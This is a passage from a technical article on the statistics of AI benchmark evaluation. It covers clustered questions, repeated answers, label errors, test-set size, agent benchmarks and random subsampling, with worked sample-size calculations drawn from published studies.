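A difficult passage that lowers two models' scores equally does not change the gap between them, so grouping matters in a paired comparison only if the gap varies from group to group. Miller's formula for this case is the same as before but uses the difference between the two models' scores on each question.

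The design effect can be much smaller for the gap between two models than for a single score, but it isn't always. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and treated each subject as a group. Across the nine pairs of adjacent models in the ranking, the median design effect was 1.88, but two pairs had design effects of 6.7 and 31.5. Without a correction for this grouping, the benchmark was too small to detect four of the nine gaps with 80% power, and with the correction it was too small to detect six.

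Each of these groups has about 860 questions, so even tiny correlations matter. A ρ of 0.001 gives a design effect of 1.88, and a ρ of 0.036 gives 31.5. One model may be better at law and the other at physics, so a different selection of subjects could reverse their order.

Whether to correct for subjects is debatable. *GYROval* cites the argument that the need to correct for clustering depends on how researchers sampled the data, not just on whether scores within a group are correlated. A team that cares only about these 14 subjects has no reason to account for others that could have been chosen. A team that wants to draw conclusions about academic knowledge in general should account for them, but 14 groups are too few to estimate the correction well. The case for correcting is clearer with reading passages, because hardly anyone cares about the particular passages in DROP.

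Anyone planning a comparison has to multiply the number of examples from the paired formula by the design effect for the gap. The earlier case of a 2-point gap and 10% disagreement needed 1,950 independent examples. With a design effect of 1.88, it needs about 3,700. Miller advises teams that estimate these quantities from a subsample to draw whole groups, because they can't measure the correlation within groups from single questions scattered across them.

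### Repeated answers to the same question

Because a language model's answers can vary from run to run, let x be its probability of answering a particular question correctly. Miller splits the variance of a single score into two parts, which for right-or-wrong answers are

variance of a score = Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)].

The first part is the variance between questions, which exists because some questions are harder for the model than others. The second is the variance within questions, averaged over all of them (E stands for the average). If the model answers each of n questions K times, and evaluators average the K scores, only the second part shrinks:

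variance of the average score = (Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]/K)/n.

In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance is then 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them.

| Answers per question (K) | Variance left | Same effect as multiplying the questions by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 50% | 2 |
| 6 | 44% | 2.25 |
| Unlimited | 33% | 3 |

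No value of K removes the first part, so repeated answers can pin down benchmark accuracy but not generalized accuracy.

New questions are therefore a better use of computing time than repeated answers. With B answers in total, n is B/K, and the variance of the average score is (K × Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)])/B, which is smallest when K is 1. In Miller's example, asking 250 questions four times each gives twice the variance of asking 1,000 questions once each. Repetition makes sense once a team has used every question it has, or when questions cost much more to write than to run.

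Researchers also overstate the sample size if they treat repeated answers to the same question as separate examples. In the design effect formula, each question is a group and m equals K. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individuals by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, five from each of four models. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407 for comparing different kinds of prompt. This correction doesn't apply to comparisons between the four models, because they all answered every prompt and differences between prompts cancel out.

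The loss can be larger. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item in a dataset ten times. Depending on the model and prompt, the ten ratings held as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Even in the 1.81 case, doubling the number of ratings to 20 would raise that figure to only about 1.9. The simplest safeguard is to average the answers to each question, then calculate the standard error from the n averages.

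If the model can answer without writing out its reasoning, evaluators can score each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct option. This removes the variance within questions, as an unlimited number of repeated answers would, but takes less compute.

Miller warns against a third approach, lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. At zero temperature, a model that would choose the right option 60% of the time always chooses it, and one that would choose it 40% of the time never does. On true-or-false questions where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1, this eliminates the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays the same, and repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score.

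### Sample size with repeated answers

Miller's sample-size formula for comparing models A and B includes the number of answers per question from each, K_A and K_B. For 80% power at the 5% level, it is

n ≈ 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/Δ².

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' within-question variances, and ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between their probabilities of answering correctly. With one answer from each model per question, the bracket equals d − Δ², so this is the earlier paired formula with its variance split into parts.

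Miller's first worked case has ω² = 1/9 and no variance within questions. Detecting a 3-point gap then takes 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. In the second case, a benchmark has 198 questions and both models have a variance of 1/6 within questions. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would only reduce it to 6.6.

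These figures contain a mistake. Miller takes ω² = 1/9 from an example with evenly spread probabilities and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, but those assumptions give ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. With the corrected value, the first case needs only 727 questions, and the detectable effect in the second falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. The numbers are illustrative in any case, and teams should estimate the variances from earlier results. If the questions come in groups, teams can use clustered versions of the three variances in the same formula.

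### How large the two parts are in practice

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the variance within and between questions for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, the variance within questions was usually larger, because current models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the variance between questions cancels out.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from random answers. Averaging many answers per question could therefore more than halve the total error. The potential gain was larger for two coding models that branched from the same partly trained model. On SWE-bench Verified, their error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the error from random answers,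 so averaging 36 answers per question would make it possible to detect gaps about a quarter as large.

HumanEval has only 164 programming problems. For models with about 50% accuracy, Wang estimated that a gap must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. With repeated runs, a small benchmark can therefore be considerably more informative than its size suggests, provided the models are similar.

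Wang's results also support Miller's warning about temperature. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the variance on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, was within questions. At 0.2, most of it was between questions, but the total was about the same.

With one answer per question, the standard error of the gap between two models was usually close to that of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n). Planners can therefore use p(1 − p) as another rough estimate of the disagreement rate, which gives about 13% for models with 85% accuracy. This estimate is too low for multiple-choice tests on which models score near chance.

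Some evaluators run a benchmark several times and use the spread of the scores as their error bar. Wang objects that this leaves out the variance between questions. Suppose two models each give the same answers on every run, and one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other 52. Repeated runs would show no spread, yet each score has a standard error of 5 points as an estimate of general accuracy.

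A drawback of averaging is that average accuracy may not be what users care about. If one model has a 60% chance of getting each question right and another has 90%, their average accuracies differ by 30 points. But if users can take a majority vote over many answers, both models will get nearly everything right. Wang made no correction for related questions, so on grouped benchmarks the variance between questions may matter more than these results suggest.

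### Scenarios, tasks and attempts in AppWorld

Agent benchmarks often combine grouped tasks with repeated attempts. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) describes AppWorld, which tests agents in a simulated world of nine everyday apps and about a hundred fictional users. Its tasks come from templates called scenarios. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), an extension of the benchmark, gives the example of a request to buy a shirt on Amazon, where the colour and size vary from task to task.

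The standard test set has 168 tasks from 56 scenarios, three from each. If the three tasks are to order a shirt in different colours, for example, an agent that can't work out how to order a shirt will probably fail all of them. The effective number of tasks is between 56, if the agent always passes or fails all three together, and 168, if the outcomes are unrelated. If the correlation between outcomes within a scenario, ρ, is 0.5, the design effect is 2 and the tasks are worth 84 independent ones.

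In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) gave a small model four attempts at each task, 672 in total. They calculated confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples the 56 scenarios instead of the tasks or attempts. With one of the interfaces tested, the model succeeded 4.2% of the time, plus or minus about 3.9 points. Treating all 672 attempts as independent would have given plus or minus 1.5 points. About 100 independent attempts would have given an interval as wide as the bootstrap's.

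A smaller version of AppWorld should therefore keep one task from each scenario. This cuts the number of tasks by two thirds, to 56. A random selection of 56 tasks would cover only about 40 of the 56 scenarios.

### Redrawing from the same data

Researchers can also make a dataset seem larger than it is by repeatedly sampling from it. This is standard practice in few-shot learning, where a method must learn new categories from a handful of labelled examples. In a typical image-recognition task, the evaluator picks five categories, gives the method five labelled images of each, and tests it on 15 more from each, using 100 images in total. The evaluator repeats this for hundreds of random tasks and divides the standard deviation of the task accuracies by the square root of the number of tasks.

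Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oops, I Sampled It Again* that because the tasks share images, the resulting interval shows how much the average would vary with new random tasks from the same images, but not with new images. Evaluators can make the interval as narrow as they like by sampling more tasks. Going from 600 to 2,000 tasks narrows it by 45% without adding any images.

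Lafargue and colleagues measured the effect on nine image datasets by comparing 600 overlapping tasks with tasks that never reuse an image. The figures below are for one of their methods, logistic regression on features from the image model CLIP.

| Dataset | Test images | 95% interval, images reused | 95% interval, no reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 840 | ±0.52 points | ±4.50 points |
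| Aircraft | 1,500 | ±0.85 | ±5.59 |
| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | ±0.87 | ±0.92 |
| Quickdraw (drawings) | 7.7 million | ±0.66 | ±0.36 |

The 840 texture images are enough for at most eight separate tasks, so 600 tasks use each image about 70 times on average. On Quickdraw, the order is reversed because the dataset has enough images for far more than 600 separate tasks. Over all nine datasets, the intervals without reuse were about four times as wide on average. (The paper's text states this ratio the wrong way round, but its table is clear.)

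The narrow intervals led to many unsupported conclusions. Of 135 comparisons between methods, 114 were conclusive with reused images but only 57 without reuse. Comparing methods on the same tasks with a paired test, still without reusing images, raised the number to 94. Pairing legitimately recovered much of the lost precision, but it did not confirm 12 of the original 114 findings.

In one further case, on Traffic Signs, the paired test favoured the opposite method. Lafargue and colleagues take this as evidence that a method can do better on a particular dataset but worse on the wider population. However, accuracy was 83% with reuse and 77% without, a difference too large for chance. The two procedures probably drew different mixes of categories, which may explain the result instead.

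The bootstrap also redraws from the same data, but it avoids this fault if researchers use it correctly. They take the standard deviation of the resampled scores as the standard error, without dividing by the square root of the number of resamples. Running 10,000 resamples instead of 1,000 makes the estimate of the standard error more stable, but it doesn't make the standard error smaller.

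## Whether moderate-sized test sets are enough

People who build a benchmark have to decide how many test examples to collect before they know which models will be tested on it. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that a moderate number is enough if the labels are reliable and the examples are hard for current systems. A few thousand such examples will show whether accuracy has risen from 80% to 81%. If many of the examples are easy, they argue, the dataset has to be dramatically larger.

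Whether a moderate-sized test set is enough depends on how small a difference between models is worth detecting. Bowman and Dahl want a benchmark to reveal any "qualitatively relevant" difference, and they suggest that a threshold of 1 point may be acceptable on a hard dataset.

The claim also assumes that the dataset is hard, so that models have room to improve, and that the labels are correct, so that better models get higher scores. Bowman and Dahl cite Card and colleagues for the final step, the calculation that a 1-point gap requires "a few thousand" examples.

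### Checking the number

Bowman and Dahl show no calculation, but the sample-size formula can supply one. It needs a disagreement rate, which the GLUE regression of Card and colleagues predicts from the weaker model's accuracy and the gap. For accuracies of 80% and 81%,

agreement = 0.4142 + 0.5819 × 0.80 − 0.4662 × 0.01 = 0.875.

The disagreement rate d is then 12.5%, and

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.125 − 0.0001)/0.0001 ≈ 9,800.

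So the comparison needs about 10,000 examples. With 3,000, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.8 points, and the power to detect a 1-point gap is only about 34%.

This result is an extrapolation that appears in neither paper, because the data behind Card and colleagues' regression are skewed towards higher accuracies. Other estimates of d give similar answers. Card and colleagues' SQuAD 2.0 regression predicts 10.4% disagreement, which requires about 8,200 examples. Wang's rough rule, p(1 − p), gives 16% disagreement, which requires about 12,600.

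A test set of 3,000 examples would be enough only if the models disagreed on no more than 3.8% of them. To disagree that little, two models that each get about a fifth of the examples wrong would have to share roughly 90% of their mistakes. Even two versions of the same model can disagree more than that. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* compares two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their accuracies were 74.3% and 73.7%, but they disagreed on 17.7% of the problems. The GLUE regression predicts 16% for that case.

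"A few thousand" fits strong models better. If the old model has 92% accuracy, close to the best GLUE results of 2020 on several tasks, the predicted disagreement is 5.5% and detecting a 1-point gap takes about 4,300 examples. Bowman and Dahl may have applied the "few thousand" figure to weaker models.

### Improvements near the ceiling

Bowman and Dahl expect future progress to come in smaller steps. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes 5% of a model's errors, just as a rise from 80% to 81% does, but they say detecting the smaller rise takes two orders of magnitude more data. For the smaller rise, the GLUE regression gives a disagreement rate of 1.6% and a requirement of roughly 125,000 examples, about 13 times as many as for the rise from 80% to 81%.

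Two models with error rates of 2% and 1.9% can disagree on at most 3.9% of examples. Even at that maximum, comparing them would take about 306,000 examples, 31 times as many as when the gap is ten times larger. The factor would be 100 if the disagreement rate d stayed constant, because the number of examples n is nearly proportional to d/Δ², where Δ is the gap.

More generally, let e be the old model's error rate and suppose the new model removes a share r of those errors. The gap is re. If disagreement is roughly proportional to the error rate, so that d = ke for some constant k, then

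n ≈ 7.85 × ke/(re)² = 7.85 × k/(r²e).

Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by about ten. The regression gives a factor of 13 because k rises from 0.62 to 0.80.

Bowman and Dahl assume that writing an example takes at least a minute, that each of ten annotators needs 45 seconds to label it, and that everyone earns $15 an hour. Allowing for some discarded examples, they estimate that a dataset of 500,000 examples would cost over $1 million. At the same rates, 125,000 examples would cost about $300,000 and 10,000 about $24,000. These are optimistic rates for simple language tasks, and problems that only an expert can write would cost far more.

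### When difficulty helps

Making a benchmark harder usually increases the number of examples needed to detect a fixed gap between models, because weaker models disagree more. Every row of the table uses the GLUE regression, and the same caution applies to the top row.

| Accuracy of the old model | Examples to detect a 1-point gain | Examples to detect the removal of 5% of errors |
|---|---|---|
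| 80% | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 5,200 | 20,200 |
| 95% | 2,900 | 42,900 |
| 98% | 1,600 | 125,600 |

Bowman and Dahl's advice works only if models' accuracies differ more on hard examples. They often do, because easy examples shrink the gap in overall accuracy. Suppose two models score 98% and 98.1%, and 90% of the examples are so easy that both models always get them right. On the remaining tenth, their accuracies are 80% and 81%. If they disagree on 16% of those hard examples, about 12,600 hard examples are enough to detect the gap. The full mixture would need about 126,000 examples, because only a tenth of them would help distinguish the models.

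More generally, if a share h of the examples are hard, removing the easy ones divides both the gap and the disagreement rate by h, so the number of examples needed falls from n to about hn.

But hard examples can be just as uninformative as easy ones. A question that both models fail doesn't help separate them. If both guess at random among four options, exactly one will be right on 37.5% of such questions on average, which only adds noise. Bowman and Dahl themselves object to building a benchmark from examples that a particular model gets wrong. A new model can then top the leaderboard by making different mistakes, even if it doesn't make fewer.

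*Certifying Compressed Language Models* shows that a benchmark's difficulty is only loosely connected to how often models disagree on it. Median baseline accuracy was 37% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 49% on MMLU. Yet compressed models typically disagreed with their originals on only 4.8% of GPQA questions, against 14.0% on MMLU. Showing that a compressed model scores within 2 points of its original therefore takes about 750 GPQA-type questions or 2,160 MMLU-type questions. These totals apply only to compression, because unrelated models would disagree more.

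### Wrong labels

Label errors make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and each recorded label is wrong with probability η, regardless of what the models answer. When the models disagree, a correct label gives credit to the model that is truly right, and a wrong label gives it to the other one. On average,

measured gap = (1 − η)Δ − ηΔ = (1 − 2η)Δ.

The disagreement rate doesn't change, because exactly one of two different answers always matches the label, even if the label is wrong. Since n is nearly proportional to d/Δ², label errors multiply it by about 1/(1 − 2η)². For true accuracies of 80% and 81%:

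| Wrong labels | Share of the gap that remains | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9,800 |
| 2% | 96% | 10,600 |
| 5% | 90% | 12,100 |
| 10% | 80% | 15,300 |
| 20% | 60% | 27,200 |

With more than two options, the loss can be smaller. If neither model ever chooses the wrongly recorded answer, both are marked wrong on every mislabelled example. The gap and the disagreement rate are then both multiplied by 1 − η, so n rises by a factor of only 1/(1 − η), an increase of 11% when a tenth of the labels are wrong.

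Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 20% of examples across several textual entailment datasets, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, are significantly ambiguous. If the labels on those examples were random, a two-way task would have a label error rate η of 10% and would need about 56% more examples than it would with no label errors.

Collecting several labels per example can take more working time than labeling more examples once each. By Bowman and Dahl's figures, an example with one label takes 105 seconds and an example with three takes 195. If each annotator errs independently 10% of the time, a majority vote of three lowers the error rate to 2.8%. That cuts the number of examples needed by 28%, but total working time rises by about a third. For statistical power alone, the extra labels save time only when annotators are wrong at least about a quarter of the time.

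There are better reasons to check labels. For a model with 98% true accuracy on a two-way task, a 2% rate of wrong labels would account for half of its apparent mistakes, and developers could spend a long time trying to fix them. Real label errors are also often systematic. Bowman and Dahl point out that a model can learn from the training set how annotators typically resolve ambiguous cases, and so outscore any individual annotator. With systematic errors, a larger test set would give a more precise estimate of the gap, but the estimate would still be biased.

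*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) looked for such problems in MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images. It flagged 134 questions where the models agreed on an answer that differed from the recorded one, though people still have to check whether those labels are wrong. The paper recommends caution when the gap between two models is smaller than the benchmark's defect rate. This advice is reasonable for systematic errors but stricter than necessary for random ones, which shrink the expected gap without reversing it.

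### GLUE and SQuAD 2.0

Card and colleagues tested whether existing datasets were large enough to detect the improvements that papers were reporting. For each accuracy-based GLUE task and SQuAD 2.0, they took the best result as of May 2020 and used their regressions to estimate the smallest gain over it that could be detected with 80% power. They compared this with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result or, for SQuAD 2.0, the average gain between leaderboard submissions. They also predicted the next gain from the trend in past results.

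| Test set | Examples | Best accuracy | Detectable gain (points) | Average past gain | Predicted next gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 94.5% | 5.26 | 1.72 | below 0 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.62 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 91.7% | 1.23 | 3.89 | 1.11 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 97.5% | 0.55 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| MNLI, matched | 9,796 | 91.6% | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
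| MNLI, mismatched | 9,847 | 91.3% | 0.68 | 1.29 | 0.34 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 91.0% | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,862 | 90.7% | 0.56 | 2.23 | 0.53 |

WNLI, MRPC and SST-2 were too small to reliably detect improvements of the size typical in the past. On WNLI, the best model made only about eight mistakes, so a successor would have to fix nearly all of them to show a reliable improvement. Card and colleagues suggest considering whether to stop using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models.

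The other datasets look adequate by this standard, but the average past gains include large early ones, such as that from BERT, a 2018 language model. Only QNLI was large enough to detect the predicted next gain, and QQP fell slightly short despite having almost 400,000 examples. These predictions are rough, as the impossible negative gain for WNLI suggests, but they support Bowman and Dahl's point that a benchmark becomes less useful as models approach the ceiling.

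Many past claims of improvement were also poorly supported. Card and colleagues estimated the statistical power behind 57 such claims on GLUE, predicting each gain from the other results. Only 46% had at least 80% power, and about half would have been statistically significant. Most of the papers had reported no significance test on the test set.

### Translation and human ratings

Moderate-sized test sets looked more adequate for machine translation. They were large enough to compare the four pairs of systems that Card and colleagues studied, which differed by 1.3 to 7.6 BLEU points on test sets of 2,000 to 3,000 sentences. Their figure of 75% power for a 1-point difference on 2,000 sentences implies a standard error of about 0.38 points, so 80% power would require a difference of about 1.1 points. Detecting a half-point difference with that power would take about 9,000 sentences. All these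 figures come from a single language pair.

Studies that used human ratings had much less statistical power. The most common design in Card and colleagues' survey of 2019 conference papers had three raters and 100 items. To estimate the power of such studies, they measured how ratings vary between people and items in several large public datasets, then simulated experiments. When the simulated ratings had high variance, as in most of the datasets, this design could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even with low variance, detecting a difference of 0.05 required at least ten ratings for each of 100 items.

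More items would hardly have helped, because raters differ in how strongly they prefer one model to the other. In the high-variance setting, the standard deviation of this preference across raters is 0.11. With three raters, the standard error is therefore at least 0.11/√3, or 0.064, and the minimum detectable effect is about 0.18 even with unlimited items. For this reason, Card and colleagues particularly recommend using more raters.

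Many evaluations now use language models as judges instead of people, which makes ratings cheaper but doesn't solve this problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) studied items from three benchmarks scored this way and concluded that collecting more items can overcome the error from sampling items, but not the error from the choice of judge. For benchmarks without a definite right answer, the condition that labels be reliable therefore applies to the judges too.

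### Agent benchmarks in 2026

Few agent benchmarks have even a thousand tasks. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) analysed 262 runs on seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Each run is one execution of a model with its supporting software. Srinivasan and Menzies used the disagreements between runs in simulations to estimate the smallest gap that each benchmark could detect with 80% power. They also tested every pair of runs, with a correction for multiple comparisons.

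| Benchmark | Tasks | Detectable gap (points) | Pairs with no significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 307 | 6.6 | 22% |
| GAIA | 165 | 13.3 | 32% |
| SciCode | 65 | 12.2 | 100% |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 30.2 | 80% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 20.7 | 40% |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 24.9 | 68% |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 22.8 | 100% |

On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the most accurate run cost $170.78 and beat a run costing $34.16 by 14.6 points, or seven tasks. That difference was not statistically significant, so a buyer can't tell from the benchmark whether the extra accuracy is real. The benchmark can rarely be used to show that two runs are about equally good, either. Only 4.8% of pairs had a 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy that stayed within 10 points of zero.

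AssistantBench couldn't have separated any of its runs. The smallest difference the exact test can detect is six disagreements, all in favour of the same run. That is 18.2 points on 33 tasks, and the best and worst runs were only 15.2 points apart. SciCode's scores also spanned a narrow range, 9.2 points. To separate runs, a benchmark needs a wide spread of scores as well as hard tasks.

Some researchers make agent benchmarks even smaller to combine them. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, built General AgentBench from samples of seven existing benchmarks, reducing 3,623 tasks to 496. The detectable gaps below assume that two models disagree on 25% of tasks. This is plausible for agents, since the same assumption gives a detectable gap of 18.7 points for the 48 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini, close to the simulated 20.7.

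| Source | Original tasks | Detectable gap (points) | Sampled tasks | Detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 3.9 | 124 | 12.2 |
| WebVoyager | 643 | 5.5 | 65 | 16.4 |
| MathHay | 602 | 5.7 | 75 | 15.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 6.2 | 50 | 18.4 |
| Tau2-Bench | 278 | 8.3 | 50 | 18.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | 230 | 9.1 | 80 | 14.9 |
| MCP-Bench | 104 | 13.2 | 52 | 18.1 |

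Pooling all 496 tasks lowers the detectable gap to about 6 points. This is enough to support one of the main findings, that GPT-5's average score fell from 60.9 to 47.1 when it had to choose among tools from every domain at once. It isn't enough to show which model is best in that setting. In the results table, GPT-5 averages 47.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 45.0, but the text calls Claude Sonnet 4.5 the strongest overall. A simple average of the seven benchmark scores also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead, by about 2 points. The order depends on the weighting, and the gap is too small to detect either way.

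The sample size also affects where Li and colleagues place a "scaling plateau", the point after which giving an agent more time to work brings no statistically significant gain. If extra time changes the outcome on 20% of the 189 tasks in their search domain, their test has only about 50% power to detect a 5-point gain. An agent that appears to have plateaued may therefore still be improving, but too slowly for the test to detect with 189 tasks.

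New benchmarks are still similar in size. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked the latest models on 206 tasks from 11 professional domains. If tasks are scored right or wrong and two models get different results on 25% of them, 206 tasks can detect a gap of about 9.6 points. If the tasks are spread evenly, each domain has about 19, enough to detect a gap of about 27 points. Verdicts on individual domains, such as the one that GPT-6.2 Astra is bad at software engineering, therefore need very large score differences to support them. Partial credit for unfinished tasks could make the scores more precise.

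### Question sets and the gaps between leading models

Size also limits older question-and-answer benchmarks. For each of 11 major benchmarks, *The Verification Tax* (2026) calculates a threshold below which it treats an improvement as unverifiable. Typical claimed improvements fell below the threshold on seven. The paper also compares published scores of well-known models from 2023 and 2024. On GPQA Diamond, a harder 198-question subset of GPQA, none of the three pairs of models was distinguishable. But across four benchmarks, 77% of the 64 comparisons were neither unverifiable nor marginal.

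The leading models of late 2026 often have similar scores. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 60, Claude Opus 5.5 a 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol a 57. On a single right-or-wrong test where two models disagree on 20% of examples, it takes about 15,700 examples to detect a 1-point gap and about 1,700 to detect a 3-point gap. The index is a weighted average of nine evaluations (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*), so its precision depends on the size and weight of each one. Averaging reduces the error, but detecting a 1-point lead would still take thousands of tasks.

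Saturation makes some comparisons impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments) and 100% on ExploitBench (a cybersecurity test). No later model can beat 100%. At lower scores, even a perfect model can improve only on the examples the old model got wrong, and the exact test requires at least six of these to show a significant difference. For an 80% chance of containing at least six, a test set has to be large enough to contain about eight on average. If the scores are simple accuracies, that means 400 examples at 98%, more than the roughly 300 problems in all of FrontierMath, and 8,000 at 99.9%.

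Moderate-sized test sets can also be too small for safety comparisons when harmful responses are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) simulated comparisons in which one model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%. Across eight test suites with up to 2,100 prompts, the power to detect this difference ranged from 15% to 59%. A two-sided test needed about 4,670 prompts per model to reach 80% power.

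That figure matches the unpaired sample-size formula, and pairing could lower it. In the best case, where the safer model fails only on prompts that the other model also fails, about 1,600 prompts are enough. The paper also notes that a suite can be too small to compare two models but large enough to put an upper bound on one model's harm rate. For example, a model with no harmful responses to 400 prompts has a harm rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence.

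### When gaps are large

Small test sets are enough for many purposes because models often differ by much more than a point. At 80% accuracy, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 2,500 examples according to the GLUE regression, while a 3-point gap takes about 1,200 and a 5-point gap about 440. Bowman and Dahl's "few thousand" examples are therefore enough if the smallest gap that matters is 2 points.

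*Music I Care About* (2026), which generates questions about pieces of music, checked this kind of calculation against real results from six models. It estimated that 300 questions were enough to detect a 6-point gap. In the results, every observed gap of at least 3.5 points was significant at that size. The 6-point estimate corresponds to a disagreement rate of about 14% under the sample-size formula.

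Even on the 48 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini, 336 of Srinivasan and Menzies' 561 pairs of runs differed significantly. Many gaps exceed 20 points because leaderboards include weak systems as well as strong ones. A test of 48 tasks can rule out poor candidates but can't reliably rank the good ones.

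## What is lost when a test set is cut at random

How much precision a random cut loses depends on whether people want to predict a model's score on the full test set or its accuracy on similar questions in general.

### The error of a random subset

Suppose an evaluator draws m of a test set's N examples at random, without picking any example twice. If a model gets a share p of the full set right, its score on the subset typically differs from its full score by

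standard error against the full set = √(p(1 − p)/m × (1 − m/N)).

The factor 1 − m/N is the finite-population correction. It reaches zero when m equals N, because a subset that contains every example gives the full test set's score exactly. The exact form of the correction is (N − m)/(N − 1), but the difference matters only when N is very small.

The correction disappears when the target is accuracy on the wider population of possible questions. The error then has two parts, the distance from the subset to the full set and the distance from the full set to the true accuracy. Their variances add up to

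p(1 − p)(1/m − 1/N) + p(1 − p)/N = p(1 − p)/m,

which is the ordinary formula for m independent examples. A random 1,000 questions from a huge benchmark are therefore no more informative about general accuracy than a benchmark that only ever had 1,000.

For a test set of 10,000 examples and a model with 80% accuracy:

| Examples kept | Error against full-set score (points) | Error against general accuracy (points) | Detectable gap (points) |
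|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 3.98 | 4.00 | 8.5 |

The last column shows the minimum detectable effect for two models that disagree on 10% of examples. It is roughly proportional to √(N/m), so keeping half the examples multiplies it by 1.4 and keeping a tenth multiplies it by about 3.2.

The finite-population correction is small when most items are removed. Li and colleagues, who built General AgentBench from samples of older benchmarks, calculate that it lowers the standard error by 5% when a tenth of the items remain and by 29% when half remain. They apply it to the differences they measure, so their error bars refer to the original benchmarks and not to agent tasks in general. *Bactrainus* (2025), a paper on questions that require combining several facts, tests proprietary models on 700 of 7,405 questions.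 With the correction, the 95% range is at most 3.5 points either side of the full-set score, compared with 3.7 points when estimating accuracy on such questions in general.

The formula also shows why a common robustness check is weak. Researchers remove some questions at random and show that the results barely change. The subset's error against the full set equals the full set's own sampling error multiplied by √(N/m − 1). If 90% of the questions remain, that factor is only 0.33, so the check tests the ranking against an error a third as large as the one already in the full set's scores. The factor reaches 1 when half the questions remain.

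*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) tested how often the top model stayed first when a benchmark of 899 questions was cut at random, using 1,000 subsets of each size. It practically always stayed first when 90% of the questions remained, and did so 94% of the time when half remained. The 94% figure is the better guide to what might happen with 899 new questions. The paper still cautions that the benchmark can't distinguish models whose scores differ by less than about 2 points.

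### Why rankings survive

The usual evidence that a cut is harmless is that models keep nearly the same order. Most studies measure this with Spearman's rank correlation. If D is the difference between a model's ranks on the two test sets, and there are k models,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × ΣD²/(k(k² − 1)).

The rank correlation between two orderings of the models is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. A high value is easy to reach when the models' accuracies vary widely, because most pairs then differ enough that even a poor test orders them correctly.

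Suppose 41 models have true accuracies of 40%, 41% and so on up to 80%, and the measured gap between any two has a standard error of 4.5 points, which corresponds to 100 examples and 20% disagreement. Neighbouring models then come out in the right order only 59% of the time, counting ties as half. But only 40 of the 820 pairs are neighbours, and models 10 points apart come out in the right order almost 99% of the time, so the expected rank correlation with the true order is still 0.97.

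| Examples | Expected rank correlation | Neighbours in the right order | Better neighbour significantly ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.94 | 56% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 59% | 4% |
| 500 | 0.99 | 69% | 7% |
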